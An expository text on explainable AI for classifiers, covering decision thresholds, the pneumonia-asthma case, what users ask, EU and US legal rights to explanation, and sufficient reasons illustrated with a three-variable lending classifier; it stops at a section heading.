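# What an explanation of a classifier must answer: why an observation was or was not put in a class, and what each input variable does

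## What is there to explain when a classifier assigns a class?

A classifier is a function that takes a description of one case, called an observation, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier might return "approve" or "reject" for a loan application, and a hospital's might return one of several kinds of tumour for a brain scan. The input variables (many authors write "features") are the quantities measured for every observation, such as an applicant's income, age and debts. Developers usually build a classifier from past cases whose classes they already know, rather than writing the function by hand. They run a learning algorithm that adjusts the function until its outputs closely match the known classes, and hope the match will hold for new cases.

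The resulting functions are often accurate but very hard to read. A neural network can need millions of multiplications to classify one observation, according to the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, and no person can follow them. The people who build, use or are affected by a classifier still want to know why an observation got its class, why it did not get another one, and what each variable does. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to answer these questions. Some of its methods are older, but Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, date its rise as an organised field to a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA set up in 2016.

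*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a small classifier with three yes/no medical tests as its input variables, so only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different observations are possible. The classifier computes the probability that a patient is pregnant from the test results and returns "yes" if that probability is at least 0.90. The paper also shows a chart of successive yes/no checks that contains no probabilities but returns the same class as the first classifier for each of the eight observations. The two work differently inside, but they are the same function from observations to classes, so any reason for a class that refers only to the inputs and the class holds for both.

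### From a score to a class

Many classifiers work in two steps: they compute a number, the score, and then apply a rule that turns the score into a class. Logistic regression, an old and still common method, shows both. It multiplies each input value by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

s(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

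Turning the score s(x) into a class requires a person to choose a threshold τ. The output is class 1 if s(x) ≥ τ and class 0 otherwise. Strictly speaking, logistic regression is therefore not a classifier on its own, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states. The score need not be a probability, though people often read it as one. The definition in the tutorials of *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) requires only that a higher score point more strongly towards one of the two classes.

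The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of the decision. In the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* compares the score to the chance of rain tomorrow and the class to the decision whether to take an umbrella. The library's default threshold for a probability is 0.5. Doctors looking for tumours would want a much lower one, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up test. In the page's insurance example, the best threshold for the company was about 0.02.

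In that insurance example, a case with a score of 0.10 falls in the negative class under the default threshold and in the positive class under the tuned one, although the case and the learned function are the same. A complete explanation of why the case got its class therefore has to mention the threshold as well as the input variables, which determine the score. A person chooses the threshold, usually with costs in mind, and analyzing inputs such as income or age won't reveal how that choice was made.

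With three or more classes, the usual classifier computes one score per class, scales the scores so that they sum to 1, and returns the class with the highest score. Whether it returns a class therefore depends on the other scores too. A class that scores 0.45 is returned if the others score 0.35 and 0.20, but not if another scores 0.55. *Multiclass threshold-based classification* (Marchetti, Legnaro and Guastavino, 2025) generalizes this rule by giving each class its own threshold, with the thresholds also summing to 1, and returning the class whose score minus threshold is largest. Equal thresholds give the usual rule. With thresholds of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the scores 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 differ from their thresholds by about −0.05, +0.02 and +0.03, so the third class is returned even though it has the lowest score.

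Whether such tuning is worthwhile depends on the data. Marchetti and colleagues report consistent improvements over several networks and data sets. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a comparison of classifiers for brain-tumour scans, fitted thresholds changed accuracy by between −0.94 and +0.37 percentage points. Some thresholds were as extreme as 0.006 or 0.99 because the classes in the data used for fitting were almost perfectly separate. Whoever explains the class has to know which rule produced it, whether the gain from tuning is large or small.

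### One case or all cases

A local question concerns a classifier's output for one observation, such as why a bank's classifier rejected a particular applicant. A global question concerns the classifier's behaviour over all observations, or over all members of one class, such as what it does with income. The answers can differ, and a global answer is not just a local answer based on more data.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) made this distinction early, in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, when most methods ranked the variables once for a whole data set. Their first example has two input variables, and one of the classes fills a right-angled triangle in the plane. Both variables are equally important over the whole data set. But near either of the two shorter sides, the class depends almost entirely on one variable, while along the longest side and at the corners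 it depends on both.

Their second illustration uses a data set of 150 irises from three species, with four petal and sepal measurements for each flower. Baehrens and colleagues built a classifier that separates *Iris versicolor* from the other two species, and it made 4 mistakes on 50 test flowers. For each flower, they then asked which change in the measurements would move it towards the other class. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor*, and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. Both belong to the class "other species", but the local reasons for putting them there point in opposite directions and can cancel out when averaged. It would be true that petal size matters globally, but someone who knew only that would not know whether a particular flower's petals were too large or too small for *versicolor*.

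### The classifier and the world

"Why?" is ambiguous in another way. Someone who asks why a patient has a low risk score may want to know how the classifier computed the score, or why the patient is safe. A case from American hospitals shows how much the two answers can differ.

In the mid-1990s a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the methods tested learned if-then rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern in the records was real, but asthmatics who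 stay at home with pneumonia are in much greater danger than others.

Suppose a doctor asks why the model gives an asthmatic patient a low risk. "Because the patient has asthma" correctly explains the model's output, since the asthma entry lowers it. But asthma does not lower the patient's actual risk, and a hospital that acted as if it did would send home the people who most need a bed. Improving the explanation would not prevent this mistake.

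The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided against using the networks, because they had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could tell what similar patterns they had learned. In logistic regression the pattern was visible as a negative weight, which the researchers could change.

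Later writers disagree about what had gone wrong. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) attributes the problem to the quantity the model predicted. The physicians wanted to know each patient's risk if all patients received the same care, but the records showed only deaths under the care patients actually received. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) gives a similar diagnosis. It argues that users were asking a predictive model a causal question, what would happen if we sent this patient home, and that editing the asthma weight by hand fixes only one symptom of the problem. This criticism seems fair, because Caruana and colleagues themselves found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and suspected the same cause. They could not confirm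 it because the records of the model's inputs and outputs do not show why the predicted risk was lower.

Researchers disagree about whether a more accurate model would reveal the process behind the data. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, warn against unjustified causal readings but expect that a model which approximates that process well enough should reveal something about it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that accuracy alone will never be enough. Testing a model's reliability means comparing its predictions with outcomes, and testing an explanation's faithfulness means comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism that produced the outcomes, so even perfect results on both would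 not establish what that mechanism is. Oh and Jin grant that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, provided that outside theory or experiment backs it up. The pneumonia case supports their argument, because a closer fit to the same records would have reproduced the asthma pattern more exactly.

Afroogh and colleagues, in a broad attack on the field, suggest that a loan model may use an applicant's age only to correct other variables for the effects of age. Age then affects the output even if it has no statistical connection with default.

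*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that whether somebody needs an explanation of the classifier or of the relationships in the data depends on their purpose. A refused loan applicant needs to know how the bank's model works, even if the model is wrong. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any particular model. The paper compares two ways of computing attributions, which are numbers that divide a model's output among its input variables. The method that credits only variables the model uses was better at showing hypothetical applicants how to lower their predicted risk of default. The method that spreads credit over correlated variables recovered more of the 40 genes that drove a simulated drug response.

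### Reading a model and probing it

The asthma pattern came to light because some of the models were simple enough to read. Caruana and colleagues wanted to keep that advantage without giving up accuracy, and used additive models, in which each variable makes its own separate contribution to a total:

total = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Each fⱼ is a curve that a doctor can look at. Their full version adds a few terms for pairs of variables. The total is a log-odds score, which the function σ above converts into a probability. A starting value of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which alone would raise the risk to about 14%, and being under 50 subtracts 0.27, which would lower it to about 8%. A doctor can read off the asthma term without any special method. On 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 input variables, the additive model with pairs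 was also slightly more accurate than the harder-to-read methods Caruana and colleagues compared it with.

For a second task, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, the same kind of model had more than 4,000 terms, which is too many curves for anyone to read. Caruana and colleagues looked at individual patients instead. Two of them had almost the same predicted probability of readmission, about 0.93, but for different reasons. The largest contributions came from the number of earlier hospital stays for one patient, and from drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy for the other.

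The alternative is to study the classifier from outside by changing the values of some input variables, running it again and observing the output. *Methods Overview* describes the general method, which is to take a sample of the data, alter it, collect the predictions for the altered data and summarise them. This works on any classifier, including one whose owner will not disclose its internals, and it still works after the owner replaces the model.

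Molnar and colleagues point out that probing a classifier by changing one variable while holding the others fixed can produce cases unlike any real one, and the classifier has had little or no data to learn from there. Probing is also limited by the number of possible cases, which is 2^d for d yes/no variables. Three variables give 8 cases, and 46 give about 70 trillion. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) rules out exact answers from queries alone unless d is small, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially.

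### A lender with three questions

A classifier with three yes/no inputs is small enough to examine completely. For example, a lender's classifier might use whether the applicant's income is sufficient (I), whether the applicant's debt is low (D), and whether a guarantor has promised to pay if the applicant does not (G). A 1 means yes and a 0 means no. The classifier approves an application exactly when I = 1 and at least one of D and G is 1.

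| Income sufficient (I) | Debt low (D) | Guarantor (G) | Class | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approved | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approved | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approved | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | rejected | A |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | rejected | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | rejected | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | rejected | |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | rejected | B |

Three rows end in approval and five in rejection. The classifier gives no separate score, but a method that needs a number can use 1 for "approved" and 0 for "rejected". The eight rows are the whole classifier, so anyone can check a proposed explanation of it by hand. They don't show how many real applicants fall in each row or who would have repaid, so we can't judge from them whether the lender's rule is wise.

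Applicant A has a sufficient income, high debt and no guarantor, so (I, D, G) = (1, 0, 0). Applicant B differs only in having an insufficient income (0, 0, 0). The classifier rejects both.

Why did the classifier reject A? Which of A's three values were enough to guarantee the rejection, whatever the others had been (later sections call this a sufficient reason), and is the answer the same for B? Why did the classifier not approve A, what would have had to be different, and would the same change have led it to approve B? A and B differ only in income and got the same class, so did income affect either rejection, and if so, how much and in which direction? Over all eight rows, what does each of the three variables do, and does any of them matter more than the others?

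## What do people ask about a classifier, and what does the law say they must be told?

Designers of automated advice have had to anticipate users' questions since at least the 1970s, when the advice came from expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules supplied by specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program for advising doctors on bacterial infections, accepted the commands WHY and HOW. When MYCIN requested a test result, a doctor could type WHY to see which rule needed it. After MYCIN reached a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led there. Most people would now phrase that second question as a why-question ("why this diagnosis?"). MYCIN's WHY applied to the program's own requests for information, which a typical classifier never makes. These explanations were easy to produce because MYCIN worked by applying the rules and only had to print them, but most learned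 classifiers have no such rules.

Szafron, Greiner and colleagues, in *Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications*, had a learned classifier to explain, and their users were molecular biologists. The classifier assigns a protein to one of 14 classes on the basis of 1,259 yes/no features, and it learned to do so from 2,539 examples. They designed their display, a chart of stacked bars, around five questions, in the order in which they say users usually ask them:

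1. What is the most likely class, and how close are the others?
2. What evidence contributed to the decision?
3. If the evidence supported more than one class, how did the classifier weigh it?
4. Where did the evidence come from, and how does it relate to the training data?
5. How did the software turn the raw data into input variables?

For one *E. coli* protein, the leading class was "transport and binding proteins" with a probability of 0.774, and the runner-up was "cellular processes" with 0.188. A biologist might stop there or ask about the evidence. The questions about training data and raw data concern what came before the classifier, and they matter for a lender too. The eight-row table lists applicant A's debt as high. Someone had to decide which debts count as high, and A may have more reason to dispute that decision than anything in the table.

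In 2009, Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied what ordinary users ask about context-aware applications, which respond to things like a user's location or activity. They recruited people online, gave them scenarios, and collected their questions. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) describes the resulting types: questions about the application's input and output, how it works (why, how, why not, what if, what else), how certain it is, and how to control it. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, still describes the goals of explanations as answers to how, why, why-not, what-if, how-to and what-else questions.

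### From methods to questions

Liao and colleagues wanted to know whether published explanation methods answer what users of commercial products ask. They first sorted the methods into nine kinds and worked out which questions each kind could answer. They took four question types from Lim and Dey: how, why, why not and what if. They drew two more from the methods. Users who ask "how to be that" want to know what change, usually the smallest possible, would put the observation in another class. Users who ask "how to still be this" want to know how much could change without affecting the class. Liao and colleagues then added questions about input (meaning the training data), output and performance, which can be answered with a description and need no special method.

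The table below reverses their list to start with the questions. The examples are questions applicant A might ask. A decision tree is a chart of successive checks.

| Question type | What A might ask | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the classifier decide in general? | Importance of each variable over all cases; a decision tree or set of rules that approximates the classifier |
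| Why | Why did it reject me? | Importance of each variable in this case; a rule that guarantees this class; variables that would change the class; similar cases with the same class or with another class; the approximating tree or rules |
| Why not | Why did it not approve me? | Variables that would change the class; similar cases with another class; the approximating tree or rules |
| What if | What if my debt were low? | A display of how the output changes with a variable; the approximating tree or rules |
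| How to be that | What would have to change for an approval? | A display of how the output changes with a variable; variables that would change the class; similar cases with another class |
| How to still be this | What could change and still leave me rejected? | A display of how the output changes with a variable; a rule that guarantees this class; similar cases with the same class |
| Input | What past cases did it learn from? | A description of the training data |
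| Output | What does "rejected" mean for me now? | A description of the output and its use |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Error rates and known weaknesses |

Seven of the nine kinds of method can help explain why an observation was put in a class, but only four can help explain why one was not. Two of those four approximate the whole classifier, one with a tree and the other with a set of rules, and Liao and colleagues warn that such an approximation may not cover every observation. Methods that rate the importance of each variable for a single observation are among the most popular, and they are listed only for "why" questions.

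### What designers hear from users

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different products. Each interviewee chose one product, described what its users wanted to understand, and listed as many of their questions as possible. The interviewee then went through cards showing the question types, said whether users asked such questions, and ranked the cards if time allowed.

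The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and 124 (73%) fell into the nine types. Of the other 46, Liao and colleagues set aside 22 that would not apply to AI products in general, such as a request for an article's summary. The remaining 24 were about how the system changes over time, how users can change it, why it uses a particular variable, what a technical term means, and other people's experience with the system.

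The 73% includes every question that belonged to one of the types, even if no explanation method answered it well, so it is not a success rate for those methods. For example, "what is the sample size?" counted under input although the original bank had no such question. Some of the 170 questions also came up after the interviewees had seen the cards, which may have raised the share.

Questions about a single output often ranked highest, and users of every product asked them, mainly when the system returned something unexpected. Liao and colleagues connect this with a finding from social science that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of what they expected. For example, a user who expected an approval and got a rejection asks "why?" but means "why not approved?". The researchers put both types of question on the same card, so we can't tell from the study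 how often users meant each one.

It does show that the difference caused trouble. Several interviewees worked on products that classify text, where the usual explanation highlights the words that contributed most to the output. One said this could not account for an error and even made it look stranger. Another worked on a product that predicts which clothes will sell, and had tried LIME, a widely used method that estimates the importance of each variable in a single case. LIME would attribute a prediction that a pair of trousers would not sell to its boot cut. The interviewee also wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference, which LIME's output didn't show.

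The software usually has no record of what the user expected, which is part of the difficulty. With two classes, the expected class is easy to infer, since someone who questions a rejection presumably expected an approval. With 14 classes of protein, the user may have expected any of the other 13, and each may need a different answer. Liao and colleagues suggest letting users name the alternative they have in mind and then ask follow-up questions.

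Questions of the type "what if" and "how to be that" ranked low, and the interviewees recalled users asking only three of them. The low ranking is weak evidence that people don't much care about such questions, because few commercial products offered any way to ask them, and several interviewees saw a use for them once they saw the card. One thought supply-chain managers could try different scenarios and see the effect on cost.

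Questions about performance ranked lowest, which surprised the researchers. Interviewees hesitated to show accuracy figures, partly because lay users find them hard to interpret and partly because accuracy on test data may differ from what users experience. But users did want to know what kinds of mistakes to expect. One interviewee said that doctors accept many false alarms because a missed tumour changes a patient's life. A user who asks about mistakes may therefore be asking about the classifier's threshold.

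General "how" questions came mainly from people who check a system's quality or can adjust it. Many were simpler than those the methods are designed to answer, and concerned only which variables matter most or whether the system uses a particular one.

Users wanted explanations mostly so they could act on them. An interviewee who worked on a supply-chain tool said that the reason for a predicted delay determines what the user does next. Nobody can do anything about the weather, but a phone call may fix a smaller problem. As with the asthma patients, the user is asking partly about the world, and a correct explanation of the tool's output may not answer that part.

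All of this is second-hand, since the designers were reporting what their users ask. They all worked for one company, mostly on products for analysis and decision support, where users have more reason than usual to want explanations.

### What the bank left out

Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, watched 12 art historians search museum collections with a tool that finds similar images. The art historians thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they worked on their own research, and nobody prompted them to ask for explanations. Three of the researchers then compared what the art historians had said with the 49 questions in the bank.

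Sipos and colleagues found 11 questions that the question bank lacked. Some were about the interface, such as what a button does or whether users can upload their own pictures, and the researchers created a new category for these. Others were about which museum an image came from, how many images the tool could return, why it showed certain images before the user had done anything, whether it learned from the user's behaviour, and who was responsible for it. The questions about museums and image counts matter more for a search tool than for a classifier with a fixed set of classes. The question about responsibility applies to any system, and a rejected applicant may well ask it first.

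The bank was also hard to use. The three researchers often assigned the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?", and needed long discussions to tell such questions apart. Counts of question types, including the 124 out of 170, therefore depend partly on judgement.

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, studied people who knew little about AI and might be affected by a system's decisions. The 24 participants, who included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers, each considered one of two systems. The first was an Austrian algorithm that used logistic regression to predict job-seekers' chances of employment. The public employment agency never put it into live use and halted it in 2021. The second was a wristband that detects when an elderly wearer falls. Each participant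 could question the researcher for 30 minutes before voting on whether to adopt the system. For the last 15 minutes, they had a shortened version of the question bank in front of them.

Schmude and colleagues sorted the questions into four groups:

- System specifications, such as the variables used, the limitations and the likely errors: 187 questions.
- Usage, such as how to operate the system, how it fits into an organisation and how to correct it: 89 questions.
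- Context, such as why anyone wants to introduce the system and who is responsible: 69 questions.
- Data, such as where the training data came from and whether it is safe: 43 questions.

Technical questions form the largest group, but participants asked many of them only after receiving the question bank, and some repeated its wording. Most questions about data also came up only after participants had received the bank. Without prompting, participants asked more about purpose and practical use. They also asked about the choice of input variables, but almost only for the employment algorithm. Participants who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks tended to ask how it worked in practice.

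These participants were deciding about a system in advance, and none of them had received a score. They had little reason to ask "Why did it reject me?", and only six questions asked how the system would handle a particular case. The study is good evidence that people want to know about purpose, responsibility and correction, but it provides no evidence that they care less about individual decisions, which the law addresses.

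### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is fully automated and affects them significantly (Article 15(1)(h)). The EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

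The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. The agency told her little except that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but the authority enforcing the ruling thought the agency had already complied. The customer sued again, and a Vienna court had to decide what the agency was required to tell her.

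That court appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said it should also supply a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

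The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, because they can't contest a decision they don't understand. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if the process is complex, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For a credit profile, the national court could find it enough for the company to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

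The ruling requires an answer to a simple form of the "how" question (which of my data did you use, and in what way?) and suggests answering "what if" or "how to be that", which IBM's designers had hardly ever heard users ask. The lender could give applicant A such an answer in one sentence, by saying that it would have approved the application if A had had low debt or a guarantor.

A short answer is easier to understand than a formula but harder to check. The Vienna court saw signs that the agency's information was wrong, because it suggested that the customer was creditworthy when the actual assessment had found the opposite. The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain any such mismatch. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the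 interests on both sides, according to the Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

### When a person makes the final decision

At many lenders, an employee looks at the classifier's output and then decides, so the decision may not count as fully automated. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, with one group excepted. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A person who is significantly affected by such a decision and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation from the organisation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision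 taken".

The duty to explain the system's role matches none of the six question types that call for an explanation method. It is closer to the questions about usage that Schmude and colleagues collected, such as how a score fits into a counsellor's work. The duty to explain "the main elements of the decision" resembles a "why" question, but those elements may include things the employee considered that were not inputs to the classifier. The wording of Article 86 does not mention how different data would have changed the result, but the Court of Justice's reading of the GDPR does.

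It is less clear when people can rely on this right. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so it formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. If a rejected applicant invoked Article 86 today, the lender could therefore reply that no system yet counts as high-risk.

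Under the amended Article 111, high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private lender that introduced its classifier in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might never owe applicant A an explanation under Article 86, although it would still have duties under the GDPR.

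### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires explanations through credit rules rather than data or AI rules. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or to tell them that they can ask for them. The duty applies whether a person or a classifier made the decision. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score, because that only restates the output.

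This duty requires a lender to answer "why" by naming the variables that counted most against the applicant, but not to answer "how to be that". For example, the official commentary on the regulation has allowed a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time. A notice to applicant A might correctly list the level of debt and the lack of a guarantor as reasons, but A could easily conclude that both have to change, when changing either one would have been enough.

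## Why was this observation assigned to this class?

The two reasons in applicant A's notice, high debt and the lack of a guarantor, are correct because together they ensure a rejection whatever A's income is, and neither is enough alone. Such a set of values is called a sufficient reason for the class.

To put this formally, let f be the classifier, x the observation and S a set of input variables. Take the values of the variables in S from x and all the other values from any possible observation z, and write the combination as (x_S; z_rest). Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use the following test for whether the values in S guarantee the class:

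f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z.

The values are a sufficient reason if they pass this test and would fail it if any one of them were removed. Many researchers call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation.

### Freeing one variable at a time

A simple procedure, which Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, teaches to students, finds a sufficient reason for any observation. It starts with all the observation's values fixed and goes through the variables in any order. For each one, it frees the variable and checks whether the values that are still fixed guarantee the class. If they do, the variable stays free, and otherwise its value becomes fixed again. For applicant A, with (I, D, G) = (1, 0, 0), the steps are:

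1. Free income. The classifier rejects both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so income stays free.
2. Free debt too. Only G = 0 is now fixed, which allows (1, 1, 0), and the classifier approves that. Debt goes back to 0.
3. Free the guarantor. Only D = 0 is now fixed, which allows (1, 0, 1), another approval. The guarantor goes back to 0.

The result is {D = 0, G = 0}. Every other order leads to the same set, so A has only one sufficient reason, and it does not include A's income.

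One pass is enough because fixing more values cannot undo a guarantee of the class. If the class is uncertain without a variable's value, it stays uncertain when other variables are also freed.

Variables freed earlier must stay free during the later checks. Take an applicant with a sufficient income, low debt and a guarantor, (1, 1, 1). Debt alone can vary without affecting the approval because the applicant has a guarantor, and the guarantor alone can vary because debt is low. If both vary, the values can become (1, 0, 0), which are those of applicant A, who was not approved. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that two variables may each be irrelevant alone but critical together.

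A sufficient reason can involve only a few of an observation's variables. Darwiche describes a neural network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in images of 16 × 16 pixels. For one image of a zero, three white pixels are a sufficient reason, so the network would return "zero" for any image in which those three pixels are white, whatever the values of the other 253. This correctly explains the network's output, but it isn't a good reason to think that the image shows a zero.

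### One rejection with two complete answers

Applicant B has an insufficient income, high debt and no guarantor (0, 0, 0). If the procedure frees income first, it ends with {D = 0, G = 0}, as it did for A. If it frees debt and the guarantor first, the classifier still rejects B whatever their values, because I = 0, and the procedure ends with {I = 0}. Both are sufficient reasons, and the one B is given depends on the order of the checks.

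Each answer is enough on its own to guarantee the rejection, but an applicant who hears only one can draw the wrong conclusion. If the lender mentions only income and B finds a better-paid job, the classifier will reject B again, because B will then be in the same position as A is now.

Darwiche and Hirth brought the term "sufficient reason" into the field in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), where they also defined a single formula that joins all the sufficient reasons, the complete reason. It is the most general condition that guarantees the class and that uses only the observation's own values, joined by "and" and "or". For the two applicants it is:

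- A: D = 0 and G = 0.
- B: I = 0, or (D = 0 and G = 0).

The sufficient reasons are the minimal ways of making this formula true. If the condition were not restricted to the observation's own values, the most general one would be the classifier's whole rule for rejection, and every rejected applicant would get the same answer. B gets the whole rule even with the restriction, because all three of B's values count against approval.

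The complete reason can also reveal that a classifier uses a variable it should not. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if it depends on protected features, such as sex, and a classifier biased if it can make such decisions. They show that the reasons behind an unbiased decision can sometimes prove that the classifier is biased. Suppose the variable I stood for a protected characteristic instead of income. Changing I alone would not reverse B's rejection, so that decision would not be biased. But {I = 0} is one of B's sufficient reasons, and a variable can appear in a sufficient reason only if changing it would change the decision for some applicant. Here, that is an applicant with low debt, whom the classifier approves if I = 1 and rejects if I = 0.

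If the classifier is in a suitable logical form, a program can compute the complete reason in time proportional to the size of that form. When the classifier has many variables, the complete reason may be too complicated to read, so a few sufficient reasons may be more useful.

### Ranges instead of exact values

With yes/no variables, a value is either fixed or free. Numbers allow something in between, and Darwiche uses a small decision tree with two inputs, age and body-mass index (BMI), to show what the definition so far leaves out. The tree returns "yes" in three situations:

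- The person is under 18 and has a BMI of at least 30.
- The person is at least 18 but under 40 and has a BMI of at least 27.
- The person is 40 or over and has a BMI of at least 25.

These thresholds divide age into three intervals and BMI into four. A person aged 42 with a BMI of 28 gets a "yes". The only sufficient reason is that the person is at least 40 and has a BMI of at least 27 but below 30, which just restates the two intervals the person falls into. It is also misleading, because the upper limit of 30 seems to matter when a higher BMI would also have led to a "yes".

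Darwiche's general reason removes this problem by allowing any range that contains the person's value. For the same person it is:

(age ≥ 18 and BMI ≥ 27) or (age ≥ 40 and BMI ≥ 25).

The person can now see that a BMI of 25 would have been enough at age 42, and that an age of 18 would have been enough with a BMI of 28.

The same idea works for inputs that are categories. In another of Darwiche's examples, a classifier puts Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A, in the class "yes" for some disease. One sufficient reason is that she has diabetes and blood type A. The general version is that she has diabetes and blood type A or B, so she also learns that she would have been put in the same class with type B. The lender's inputs are all yes/no, so the general reason and the complete reason are the same there.

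### Guarantees over impossible inputs

All these guarantees cover every combination of values that the free variables could take in theory, including many that no real case has. Bassan and colleagues report a common criticism that this makes sufficient reasons rigid and often too long to be informative. A value may have to stay in the reason only because removing it would allow an unrealistic counterexample.

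One reply is to exclude impossible inputs. Suppose guarantors never sign for applicants with high debt. The rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) then disappear from the lender's table, and the lender rejects every remaining applicant with D = 0, so A's sufficient reason shrinks from {D = 0, G = 0} to {D = 0}. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) gives an example in which one reason for granting a student an interview includes taking two courses, P and A. Nobody can take A without P, so P is redundant and the constrained version of the reason drops it. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports that such background knowledge substantially shortens sufficient reasons and makes them faster to find.

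Constraints can also add unwanted reasons. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, describe a classifier with two binary inputs that returns 1 exactly when the first is 0. If the first input can never be 1 while the second is 0, then a 0 in the second input guarantees a 0 in the first. A 0 in the second input is therefore a sufficient reason for class 1, even though the classifier never uses that input.

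The number of superfluous reasons can grow exponentially. In another of their examples, the classifier uses only the last variable, but a constraint makes that variable equal to 1 exactly when at least about half of the others are. With 21 variables, an observation in which every variable equals 1 has 184,757 sufficient reasons, and all but one are sets of ten variables that the classifier does not use.

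Cooper and Amgoud solve this by discarding any reason whose coverage (the set of possible observations it applies to) lies strictly inside that of another. In both examples this leaves only the variable that the classifier uses. However, it also makes reasons considerably harder to compute. Working from a sample of observations makes the computation much easier, but the reasons given for different observations may then no longer be consistent with one another.

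Another difficulty is that constraints are claims about the world and may be wrong. If the lender tells A that high debt alone led to the rejection, and a guarantor then signs, the classifier will approve A. A would have known this was possible from the longer reason. When the question is what the classifier does, it therefore seems safer to add only constraints that hold by definition, such as the rule about courses.

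### Anchors and other reasons that almost always hold

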